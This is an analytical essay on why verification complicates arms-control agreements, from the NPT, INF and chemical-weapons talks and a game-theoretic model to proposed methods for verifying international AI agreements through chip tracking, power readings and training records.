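Safeguards mattered most in 2026. The last draft had one paragraph in brackets, which usually mark text that negotiators have not agreed on. It expressed "serious concern" about unresolved non-compliance with safeguards agreements, called for a prompt return to compliance, and stated that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) prints the paragraph in full. The United States insisted on naming Iran, and Iran refused. According to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), Iran also objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded plants.

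The conference president, Do Hung Viet, never put the draft to a decision. He told reporters that no single state had blocked consensus, because there was no consensus to block. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) likewise contrasts Russia's lone objection in 2022 with a conference that several countries were prepared to hinder. The nuclear-weapon states had worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments, and many other members had lost enthusiasm for what remained. Elbahtimy thinks other differences could also have prevented agreement on the text. Still, the paragraph on Iran was the one negotiators were fighting over at the end.

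Safeguards were therefore central to one failure in seven, and that dispute was over how to describe a state's record and whether to condemn the states that had bombed it, not over how to inspect. Technical language on safeguards has been relatively easy to agree on. A table in UNIDIR's *Unpacking the challenge of consensus at the NPT Review Conference* shows that all five conferences with a substantive outcome (counting 1995) adopted wording on the effectiveness of safeguards. However, it also shows wording on a test ban at all five, although members fought bitterly over that subject and the 1985 document openly recorded their disagreement. A subject's appearance in a final text is therefore weak evidence that it caused no trouble.

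Review conferences are also a somewhat unfair test of the claim. They examine a treaty whose inspection rules already exist, so they probably produce fewer disputes over verification than talks on a new treaty do.

### How two deadlocks over inspection ended

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Earlier missile agreements had relied on each side's satellites and other national technical means for verification. The Soviet Union had treated on-site inspection as espionage for decades, so one might expect verification to have been the last obstacle to the treaty.

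Most of the delay in the INF talks came from issues other than verification. The Soviet Union wanted to count British and French missiles, keep some of its own in Asia, and tie the treaty to limits on American missile defence. Gorbachev dropped the link to missile defence in February 1987, and in July he agreed to give up the missiles in Asia too. Giving up the missiles in Asia made verification easier, because under a total ban a single missile would prove a violation, and inspectors would not have to count missiles against a limit.

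Gorbachev also accepted inspection, and the United States then asked for less of it, which ended the deadlock over access. The Americans had proposed wide rights to visit suspect sites, but American agencies and companies realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in the United States. The final treaty limited visits mainly to bases, support facilities and elimination sites that the parties had listed. Each side could also post inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile factories.

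Much the same happened with the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 1984 the United States proposed "challenge inspections", under which a member could demand an inspection at short notice and the accused state could not refuse. The Soviet Union rejected the idea until August 1987. After it accepted, the United States began to worry about its own secret sites, and negotiators took another five years to finish the treaty.

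They settled on managed access. A member can demand an inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the organisation's executive council votes to stop it. But the inspected state can cover equipment, switch off computers and negotiate how much inspectors see inside, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to show it is complying. British officials had tested these methods at their own military sites.

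Issues other than inspection also held up the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush gave up two demands that had angered other governments, a right to retaliate with chemical weapons and a right to keep 2 per cent of the American stockpile until every state capable of making such weapons had joined. To satisfy developing countries, Western exporters promised to review their controls on chemicals. The negotiators finished in September 1992. No member asked for a challenge inspection in the first 25 years after the convention took effect in 1997, so nobody knows how well the compromise on inspections would work against a state with something to hide.

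### What can a database of treaties show?

Two studies published by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament come closest to quantifying the role of verification. Both came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, so they are early explorations of the data.

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body can check what states do. At the second, states report on themselves, and at the third they can only consult one another. The fourth level, no oversight at all, is the largest group, with nearly 40 per cent of the agreements. The paper also counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

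They call the lack of oversight a political choice, but in some cases oversight may have been unnecessary. When Britain and the United States limited their warships on the Great Lakes in 1817, each could see the other's ships from the shore. The categories are also not clear-cut. Tefera and colleagues place the SALT agreements in the age of independent inspection, although Mayhew and colleagues point out that those agreements provided for no inspectors.

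*Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026) scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 for the strength of their verification. The score combines six features. The number of verification mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access each have a weight of 2. Automatic inspections and coverage of more stages in a weapon's life each have a weight of 1.5. The independence of inspectors and provisions for national technical means have lower weights.

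| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I (American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, 1991) | 58.7 |
| New START (its successor, 2010) | 56.8 |
| INF Treaty | 53.7 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 48.8 |
| Open Skies Treaty (observation flights) | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.4 |
| Seabed Treaty (no nuclear weapons on the ocean floor) | 13.8 |

Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, with many exceptions. Miars and colleagues attribute the exceptions to the politics of each negotiation. This explanation is plausible, but the scores can't demonstrate it because political conditions are not among the six features.

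The researchers chose the weights themselves, though their online tool lets readers change them. Under their weights, the Antarctic Treaty, which lets members' observers enter any station at any time, scores slightly lower than the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. The scores measure what an agreement provides for on paper, so the Iran deal ranks fourth even though much of its monitoring ended within six years.

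Both studies cover only agreements that states concluded, which is their main limitation as evidence about deadlocks. Suppose that 100 negotiations produced 60 treaties, of which 24 had no oversight. Disputes over verification could have caused all 40 failures or none of them, and the 60 treaties would look the same. The 24 treaties without oversight would also be ambiguous. Some might deal with matters that nobody needed to inspect, while others might resemble the 1963 test ban, which has no inspection clause because the negotiators failed to agree on one.

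## Why is verification so hard to agree on?

The test-ban talks stalled for months over whether to allow three inspections a year or seven, and some states have kept inspectors out even when they had no weapons to hide. This is puzzling because inspectors cost very little compared with weapons, and a government that intends to comply could admit as many as a government that fears cheating asks for.

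Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, offer the most precise explanation, which they call the transparency–security trade-off. Inspectors who can tell whether a state is keeping an agreement will usually learn other things too, some of which would help an enemy defeat the state. A state may therefore refuse inspection even if it means to comply. They argue that fear of cheating alone can't explain why agreements are rare, because a state could end that fear by opening its territory to inspectors if doing so were safe.

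### A deal without inspectors

In the model, one state could build a new weapon and another, the monitor, wants to prevent this. The two states also divide something both want, such as territory or influence, worth 1 in each period. Under a deal, the monitor gives the other state a larger share in return for not arming, and stops doing so if it catches that state cheating.

Suppose that the monitor has only its own satellites and spies. A deal can then hold only if

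δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | How much a state values the next period compared with this one | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon | 0.2 |
| τ | Chance that the monitor detects the work, if it has not yet succeeded | to be found |
| k | Cost of one period of work | 0.1 |
| S | What both states together gain from having a deal | 1 |
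| W | What conflict would be worth to the arming state once it had the weapon | 8 |
| V | What the arming state would get if it was caught and the deal collapsed | 4 |

S, W and V are totals over all future periods. With δ at 0.9, the total the two states can divide is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10.

The right-hand side is what the arming state expects to gain from one period of cheating. It pays k, and it has a chance λ of getting W instead of V. The left-hand side is what it expects to lose. The monitor can offer it at most S as a reward for compliance, and will withdraw that reward if the weapon appears or if it detects the work. With the values in the table,

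0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8τ) × 1 ≥ −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × (8 − 4)

0.18 + 0.72τ ≥ 0.62, so τ ≥ 0.61

The monitor therefore needs about a 61 per cent chance of detecting the work in each period. A state that cheated in every period would have a 29 per cent chance of finishing the weapon before the monitor caught it, but the risk of losing the reward would deter it.

How fast a state can arm matters a great deal. If λ were 0.3 instead of 0.2, even certain detection would not be enough, because the weapon would too often be ready before the monitor could respond. Coe and Vaynman exclude such cases by assuming that each period is short and that little arming can happen within it. They conclude that good enough monitoring always makes a deal possible, as long as it reveals nothing else, but this doesn't cover a weapon that a state could finish before anyone reacted, which was Cochran's worry about stocks of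 plutonium.

### A deal with inspectors

If satellites and spies fall short of 61 per cent, inspectors could make up the difference. But what they learn may also improve the monitor's chances in a war or an arms race. A deal with inspectors has to meet the earlier condition, with a higher τ and with S and V adjusted for the monitor's advantage. It also has to meet another:

1 + δM − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

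M is what conflict would be worth to the monitor if it struck while the other state was open to inspection. Either state can break the deal openly. The monitor can attack using what the inspectors have learned, and the arming state can expel the inspectors and start work on the weapon. (V keeps its original value of 4 here, because the inspectors would be gone.) The left-hand side adds up what these two options are worth, plus 1 for the current period, which the states have already divided. If the sum is more than the total available, no division will keep both of them in the deal. In the example,

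1 + 0.9M − 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 4) ≤ 10, so M ≤ 5.31

Without inspections, conflict would leave the monitor with 5 of the total of 10, after 4 goes to the other state and 1 is lost in fighting. If inspections improve the monitor's prospects by more than about 6 per cent, it would therefore rather attack than keep the deal.

Whether that leaves enough room depends on how much each inspection reveals. Suppose the monitor can detect 40 per cent of cheating without inspections. Suppose each ten percentage points that inspections add to this figure raises M by a fixed amount and lowers the inspected state's prospects by the same amount.

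| Added to M by each ten points of detection | Detection needed to deter cheating | Most detection the inspected state can safely allow | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 64% | 100% | Yes, easily |
| 0.10 | 68% | 71% | Yes, just |
| 0.20 | 82% | 56% | No |

In the last row, no level of openness satisfies both states. Inspections that detected 82 per cent of cheating would reveal so much that the monitor would attack, while inspections that detected 56 per cent would not deter cheating. (The level needed is above 61 per cent in every row because a monitor with better prospects in war demands a larger share, so it has less to offer as a reward.)

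The trade-off is worst where the banned activity takes place next to other secrets. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material with a ban on making it into weapons. Inspectors could check the production ban at a few large plants. They would have to visit many military bases to check the weapons ban, because the work is small in scale and could pass for tests of ordinary explosives. An outside body such as the IAEA could ease the problem by telling the monitoring state only whether the inspected state was complying. But the inspected state would have to believe that its enemies had no spies in that body.

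The model leaves out most other reasons for failure. Both states know all the values except whether the other is secretly arming, and they never fail to agree on how to divide the gains. The model therefore can't show that verification is a more common obstacle than quarrels over terms. According to *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger 2024), both sides must first be open to a deal in principle, which they may not be if each is holding out for concessions on other matters.

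### Iraq's palaces

Nobody can measure M or W for a real government, so Coe and Vaynman rely on what officials said and wrote about the risks. Their most striking case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, for which they draw on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz.

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing UN inspectors. Almost all the visits it obstructed were to places connected with Saddam Hussein's own safety, especially his palaces and the Special Security Office. Inspectors had good reason to search the palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. Meanwhile, the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams. In recordings captured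 after the 2003 invasion, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took his refusals as evidence of hidden weapons.

The trade-off explains Iraq's obstruction after 1996 better than the American interpretation did, since Iraq had no weapons to hide. It explains the earlier years less well, because Iraq was still concealing parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological one, much of which became known only after Saddam's son-in-law defected in 1995.

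Coe and Vaynman also claim that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspection and there would have been no war in 2003. This claim is much more doubtful, because inspectors returned in November 2002 and entered presidential palaces, and the United States still invaded four months later. Four months was arguably too short to show that Iraq had given up its programmes for good, particularly as it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. But the American government also wanted Saddam gone, and it is hard to say what inspection result would have changed its mind.

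### Battleships but not bombers

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships in treaties signed at Washington in 1922 and London in 1930. They also discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none.

The naval treaties had no inspections and hardly needed them, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open. The British Admiralty thought there could be "no real doubt" about the number of ships or the size of their guns. Aircraft were much harder to count because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have checked the factories, as Allied inspectors had done in Germany after 1919. But Britain did not want inspectors at home, because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low and its safety depended on keeping this secret. The United States worried that Japan might learn about American defences in the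 Philippines.

The contrast between ships and aircraft is good evidence for the theory, because the same governments considered limits on both in the same years. The British motive fits less well. Ministers were especially afraid that France would discover the shortages and stop believing Britain's promise to defend it under the Locarno treaty of 1925, whereas in the model the danger is that the monitor might attack. France and Germany also disagreed about the limits themselves, which inspectors could not have settled. France wanted Germany to remain weaker, while Germany demanded equality and walked out of the disarmament conference in October 1933.

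### Three explanations for one treaty

The Cold War provides a before-and-after test of the theory. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' missiles and bombers at their existing numbers, with inspections that the Soviet Union rejected. In 1972 the two governments signed the SALT I agreements, which limited missile launchers without any inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit the satellites launched in the meantime. They point out that satellites could detect silos and submarines but not the missiles inside, so SALT I limited silos and submarines.

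Vaynman has since published a different explanation with Volpe. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), they report that American intelligence had already found the main Soviet launch sites by 1962. The difficulty was that Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch pads. By the early 1970s, missiles stood in hardened silos and space rockets had become larger and visibly different, so analysts could tell them apart. A simpler explanation is that the freeze of 1964 would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States, but by 1972 the two countries' forces were roughly equal.

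All three conditions changed between 1964 and 1972, so comparing the two negotiations can't show which mattered most. The decision to limit launchers suggests that what satellites could see affected the terms, but it doesn't show that satellites made the agreement possible.

The evidence on the INF Treaty of 1987 is better because it includes debates inside both governments. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the Soviet General Staff objected that inspectors of Soviet forces in Europe would "see all that shame", meaning how weak and disorganised some divisions were. The political leaders outvoted him, having concluded that inspections would embarrass the army more than they would endanger the country.

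The banned SS-20 and the SS-25, which the Soviet Union could keep, had the same first stage and came from the same factory. American engineers built an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that measured the second stage through the closed canister, so inspectors could tell which missile was leaving without learning how the SS-25 worked. In the model's terms, the scanner raised τ while adding very little to M.

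By 1986 Soviet leaders had changed their opinion of the risk, even though Soviet secrets had not changed much. Alecsandru (2020), in *The Practices of Strategic Arms Control Negotiations*, criticises Coe and Vaynman for not examining the people who make such judgements, and argues that trust between negotiators determines how much verification they settle for. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, agree that leaders can change their minds about how much secrecy they need. But they point out that states often negotiate without trusting each other to comply, and need only believe that the other side would benefit from a deal. Trust is difficult to test as a cause because leaders who have just signed a treaty are likely to say they trusted each other.

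Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This figure measures the size of the races, but not how much of that spending states would have avoided without the trade-off.

### Which technologies are hardest to check?

Vaynman and Volpe argue that the severity of the problem depends on two properties of the technology.

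Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop it, where they deploy it and how quickly they could convert it. A battleship doesn't look like a cargo ship, but many military drones look exactly like civilian ones. The harder it is to tell the uses apart, the more monitoring an agreement needs.

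Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Nuclear weapons and power stations do a few important jobs, mostly at separate sites, so an inspector at a reactor learns little about the rest of the armed forces or the economy. Both use aircraft widely, and an inspector at an aircraft factory might learn about many other products. Higher integration therefore makes each inspection more dangerous to the inspected state.

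| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970: the best prospects | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or restrict inspectors |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspection | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

They sorted 24 technologies this way, which gave 29 cases because some technologies changed over time. Five cases fell into the bottom right-hand corner, which they call the "dead zone". Of these, only biotechnology produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections.

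Satellites moved into the dead zone during the Cold War. In the 1960s they did a few specialised jobs, and American intelligence was confident that it could recognise one carrying a nuclear weapon. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned such weapons from orbit without providing for verification. Over the next decade, satellites took on many more military and commercial tasks. Spacecraft also became able to meet and dock, and one that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it.

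When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, the Soviet Union wanted the ban to include the American Space Shuttle. The United States refused, but could not work out how to prove the shuttle was harmless. The talks stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the same governments signed the SALT II treaty on missiles in June 1979, so poor relations do not explain this failure. The failures of the 1980s are weaker evidence that verification was the obstacle. The Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that inspections could expose too much, but from 1983 it was also pursuing missile defences in space, which a ban might have obstructed.

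The classification has some weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe used their own judgment to score each technology, already knowing which ones had led to agreements. Of the six cases of technologies that were hard to tell apart but narrow in use, only three produced agreements. States may also have avoided limits on drones and cyber weapons because they wanted to use them. Even a narrow technology can be dangerous to inspect if the site is a target, and Iran now gives this reason for hiding its enriched uranium.

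### How much certainty is enough?

In the worked example, the monitor needed a 61 per cent chance of detection. Real officials would have to guess the numbers behind that figure. If they thought the weapon would make conflict worth 7 to a cheat instead of 8, the required chance would fall to 36 per cent, and if they thought 9, it would rise to 86 per cent. Two officials could therefore agree on what every satellite and seismometer could detect and still disagree about whether verification was adequate.

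How much monitoring a treaty needs also depends on its terms. Coe and Vaynman argue that a ban on nuclear weapons would need closer monitoring than a limit of one hundred, because a secret weapon would give a cheat a much greater advantage over an opponent with none than over one with a hundred. A total ban, like the one in the INF Treaty, makes violations easier to recognise, but the consequences of missing one are more serious.

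In *The Politics of Verification*, Gallagher looks for the cause of these disagreements inside governments. She studied the test-ban negotiations from the Eisenhower to the Clinton administration and found that American assumptions about verification had shaped domestic debate in ways that made stable agreement harder. A treaty needs both a bargain between countries and a coalition of supporters within each country, and those supporters may want different things from verification.

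Daley, who draws on her history, gives the example of decoupling, which means exploding a bomb in an underground cavity large enough that a much weaker shock reaches distant seismometers. The effect is real, but nobody could say for certain how useful it would be to a cheat. Opponents of a test ban assumed ideal rock and a perfectly concealed excavation. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig such a cavity unnoticed. Both sides relied on sound physics, but they could not use it to settle how much risk to accept.

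Coe and Vaynman reply that such disputes matter only because of the trade-off. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a government could satisfy its hawks by agreeing to as much monitoring as they wanted. This argument is convincing for hawks who would accept a properly monitored treaty, but not for people who oppose the treaty itself, as the American weapons laboratories did in the test-ban talks of the late 1970s.

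Maynard Glitman, the chief American negotiator of the INF Treaty, also wrote that the talks could have failed over the search for monitoring that would "at least approach 100 percent certainty" of detecting Soviet cheating. The model doesn't explain this demand, since deterrence in the model never requires perfect detection. Domestic politics is the likelier reason, because two-thirds of the Senate had to approve the treaty and any gap in the monitoring would give opponents an argument against it. Egel and Vaynman warn that domestic pressure for more transparency than compliance requires can cause a deal to fail.

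### Demands that nobody expected to be met

From 1982 to 1990, the United States and the Soviet Union renegotiated the verification of two treaties that limited the size of nuclear explosions. Neither treaty had been ratified, but both governments had observed them since 1977. In *The politics of verification*, Van Der Vink and Paine (1993) argue that these talks showed how people can misuse technical arguments for political ends. They add that the talks were useful whatever the motives behind them, because they produced new verification procedures and changed attitudes to Soviet compliance.

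Governments have also proposed inspections because they expected a refusal. According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States sometimes offered terms it considered unsafe for itself, confident that the Soviet Union would reject them and take the blame. A senior American official later said that the inspections proposed for the 1964 freeze were no more acceptable to his own side than to the Russians. In 1984, American intelligence agencies, the Joint Chiefs and the State Department objected to a draft on chemical weapons, arguing that the United States should not propose what it could not accept.

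The United States signed both the INF Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention after cutting back its own demands for inspection, which suggests that it wanted the treaties. A government can therefore make an insincere demand for inspection and still welcome the treaty. Such a government may never have worked out how inspections would burden it, because it didn't expect to have to admit any inspectors.

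A government's response to a less revealing method is a better clue to its motives. A government worried about secrets should be willing to accept something like the X-ray scanner, which protects them, while one looking for an excuse to refuse will find fault with that too.

### Trade secrets

Companies object to inspection for commercial reasons, and governments often repeat their objections. West Germany's fear of Soviet spies among the IAEA's inspectors was commercial. Vaynman and Volpe found that West German officials, in talks with the Americans in 1967, mentioned no military risks beyond the nuclear programme. They even saw a military benefit, because inspections would show the Soviet Union that West Germany was not building a bomb and so give the Soviets less reason to attack.

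Trade secrets should be easier to deal with than military ones. Losing a trade secret costs a company money, and other governments can compensate for that with trade or technology. Military information is harder to compensate for, because an enemy can't credibly promise never to use it. While an army worries mainly about its enemies, a reactor builder has as much reason to fear an inspector from a friendly country with a rival industry as one from a hostile country.

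### Where the explanations can be told apart

The explanations overlap, but they predict different objectors and different ways out of a deadlock.

| Explanation | Who should object | What should end the deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency–security trade-off | The inspected state, mainly over sites near other secrets | Less revealing inspections, or better satellites |
| Domestic politics | Groups within a government, even after the other side gives way | A new coalition at home |
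| Pretext | A government that has other reasons to avoid the treaty | A change in what that government wants |
| Disagreement over certainty | People who agree about the instruments but not about the risk | Joint tests, or limits that make cheating less valuable |
| Commercial secrecy | Companies, whoever the inspectors are | Confidentiality rules and equal treatment of competitors |

Iraq's obstruction after 1996 matches the trade-off closely, because it was concentrated at the sites that protected Saddam. The test-ban talks of the late 1970s fit Gallagher's account better, because the opposition continued after the Soviet Union gave way. There is also some evidence that joint tests help. Egel and Vaynman report that American and Soviet scientists ran verification experiments together, which led both governments to revise their views of what the instruments could measure. The two treaties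 limiting the size of explosions entered into force in 1990. Better instrument data had settled the dispute about measurement, but American opponents of a complete test ban still wanted to keep testing.

The American rejection of the biological weapons protocol in 2001 is much harder to classify. The United States objected both that the inspections were too weak and that they would expose secrets, as we would expect if the trade-off were severe. But a government that simply disliked the treaty could have made the same objections, and the American attempt to end the talks altogether supports that explanation. However, according to a history of the Soviet biological programme that Coe and Vaynman cite, the United States had already opposed stronger monitoring in 1991, mainly to protect its biodefence programme. The concern about secrets was therefore at least ten years old by 2001, so officials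 probably did not invent it to get out of the protocol.

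## What could inspectors count under an AI agreement?

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), by Mauricio Baker of Stanford University, was one of the first detailed attempts to apply nuclear experience to AI. It deals mainly with training, in which developers produce an AI model by running large amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips. Baker found no known major failure by the strongest nuclear inspection systems, although they had faced only a few known attempts at serious cheating. He concluded that governments could make AI training about as easy to check as things they already check in nuclear arms control, if they developed an affordable way to inspect chips without exposing secrets and set up a limited initial inspection system that they could extend quickly. He roughly estimated that the direct cost of inspections would be no higher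 than that of nuclear safeguards.

Baker expected states to object to disclosing the locations of their data centres, but argued that nearly all states had disclosed their nuclear plants, and that the United States and the Soviet Union had even disclosed nuclear weapon bases. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2023, because Iran has since kept inspectors away from its enriched uranium, partly for fear of air strikes. Large data centres are also vulnerable to air strikes because they can't be moved.

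### What would each obligation require?

Training produces a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can then run the model, a process called inference. An agreement could regulate training or inference.

| Obligation | Evidence of compliance | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on training compute | Where the chips are, and how many operations each training run used | Undeclared chips, and doubt about what declared ones did |
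| A pause in training | Chips switched off, or proof that the working ones do only permitted work | The same chips can do both permitted and banned work |
| Required safety tests | Genuine results, and proof that the tested model is the one in use | The tests themselves are immature |
| A ban on certain uses | Records of what users asked for and what the model produced | Private or military content, and uses that need few chips |

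*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) from the American research institute RAND, argues that most such rules raise the same problem. Inspectors have to identify the models, data and code a developer used before they can test whether these comply. The paper adapts an IAEA framework and divides the work into four checks on whether a state's declaration is correct and complete, as nuclear safeguards also require. In two of them, inspectors check whether the state produced its models and their outputs as declared, and whether these have the required properties. In the other two, they look for undeclared work in known data centres, and for hidden data centres or collections of chips.

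A pause is easiest to check if the chips are off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require states to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify. Inspectors would then confirm that the chips stayed off, without having to learn what anyone had used them for. But few governments would want to give up AI services altogether, and the draft also provides for continuous checks on chips that stay on.

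Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that governments could not yet verify rules on computations in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. They expected rules on AI weapons to remain hard to verify even then, because the devices move around and armies keep them secret. These are expert judgements rather than test results, though the report makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions about secrecy and how quickly the technology will change.

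### Why do most proposals start from chips?

Inspectors could count chips, because chips are physical objects. Developers also need data and algorithms, but anyone can copy those. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three advantages of regulating compute: large training runs need visible buildings and a great deal of power, governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and engineers can count the operations. The supply chain is also narrow, with fewer than two dozen factories making the most advanced classes of chip in 2023.

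Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips in preference to looking for secret data centres. A hidden data centre may be hard to find, and developers are learning to train one model across several sites, so the size of any single building will matter less. (Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, an American non-profit that believes advanced AI would probably kill everyone if developers built it under present conditions.)

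A particle of uranium shows how far someone enriched it, even years later. But *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors at a data centre would find no such physical trace of a banned computation. They would have to watch the chips at work or rely on records.

### Counting chips

The first step is a register that gives each chip a unique number and tracks it from the factory to the scrapyard. Ansari rates this as near-term, meaning it needs engineering but no new research. Governments would have to declare chips sold before the register began, and inspectors would check those declarations on site.

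Inspectors could start almost at once. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), they could count chips, look for tampering and install cameras with existing technology, if states let them in. They would not have to check every chip, because the rule for sampling sealed containers works here too. Take a declared stock of 100,000 chips:

| Chips missing | Checks needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one gap |
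|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 299 |
| 100 | about 2,950 |
| 10 | about 25,900 |

A team could make 299 checks in a short visit, but 25,900 checks would cover more than a quarter of the stock. Whether inspectors need to check that many depends on what ten chips could do. Suppose, as a round figure, that each chip carries out 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A training run of 10^26 operations would then take 1,000 chips about eight years and ten chips about 800 years. If the agreement set its limit at that size, inspectors could safely ignore the loss of ten chips.

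Real stocks are far larger than 100,000 chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of one type of AI chip in the third quarter of 2026, so 100,000 is less than two weeks' supply from one company. Inspectors need about 300 checks to detect a loss of 1 per cent, whatever the size of the stock. But they need about 3,000 to detect a loss of 1,000 chips from a stock of a million, because that is only 0.1 per cent.

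Inspectors could also use the timing of chips' replies to estimate where the chips are. A signal cannot travel faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply reaches a server within 10 milliseconds of the request is at most 1,500 km away. Replies to several servers narrow down the area. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of a few dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. A software version could be ready soon, but the method needs better protection against tampering before one government could rely on it to check another.

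Like the old safeguards in Iraq, counting chips would check only what a country had declared. Inspectors sampling the register could discover that registered chips were missing, but to find chips that were never registered, they would also need factory records, trade data and other governments' intelligence. Even a perfect count would not show what the chips were doing. A data centre could train a banned model with every declared chip in place, just as a reactor can be misused while all its declared material is accounted for.

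### Power readings and satellite images

A data centre's electricity meter can already give a rough idea of how much its chips are working, and satellites can already detect large buildings and the heat they give off. But a climate simulation can use as much power as AI training, so these methods are better at finding a site than at showing what it is used for.

Sensors closer to the chip may show more. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the power drawn by a single Nvidia H200, a high-end AI chip, ten million times a second. Their software learned from 930 five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference and other computing. It was right 97 per cent of the time, even with AI models it had not been trained on. They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference. An improved detector, built without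 examples of the disguise being tested, caught at least 99 per cent of the training for three of the four.

This is a promising result for one chip in a laboratory. If the software mislabelled 3 per cent of 100,000 chips, inspectors would have 3,000 errors to sort out after each round of readings. Longer recordings would help if the errors were random, but not if the software always misread certain kinds of work. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that some other kinds of work use power in the same pattern as training, and that detectors nearly always mistake them for training. An alarm would therefore justify a closer look but not prove a violation.

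Inspectors could instead check whether the readings match the operator's declaration, which is a narrower question than what the chip is doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) takes this approach, again with one H200, using recordings of training hidden inside declared inference.

### Records of training runs

An operator can also keep records of what its chips did. During training, it saves copies of the weights at intervals and records which data it used in between. An inspector picks a few intervals at random, repeats the computation for each from the copy saved at its start, and checks that it leads to the next copy. This would show that the declared run took place, and the inspector would have to repeat only part of it.

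The inspector then subtracts the verified work from the total that the chips could have done, using power readings to estimate how busy they were. At the assumed speed, 100,000 chips can carry out about 3.1 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. If records account for 95 per cent of this, about 1.6 × 10^25 operations remain unexplained. That is too few for a training run of 10^26, so the operator has shown that these chips did not break a limit of that size. But it is more than 10^25, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Accountants at large reprocessing plants also find that a small unexplained share of a large total can exceed the amount that matters.

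These methods are still at the research stage. One difficulty is that chips may add the same numbers in a different order, which slightly changes the result, so a repeated computation may not match the original exactly even if no one cheated. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 researchers at which one team presented a prototype that overcomes this problem for inference. Doing the same for training was still a topic for future research.

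### Devices built into the hardware

Many AI chips already have counters that record their activity. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses these counters to separate training from other work, and tests them against operators who try to deceive the software. This approach is cheap because no one has to install anything. But Ansari warns that manufacturers designed the counters to find faults, not to resist a hostile government. Participants at the May workshop likewise thought evidence produced inside a data centre would not be enough on its own if a powerful state controlled the building.

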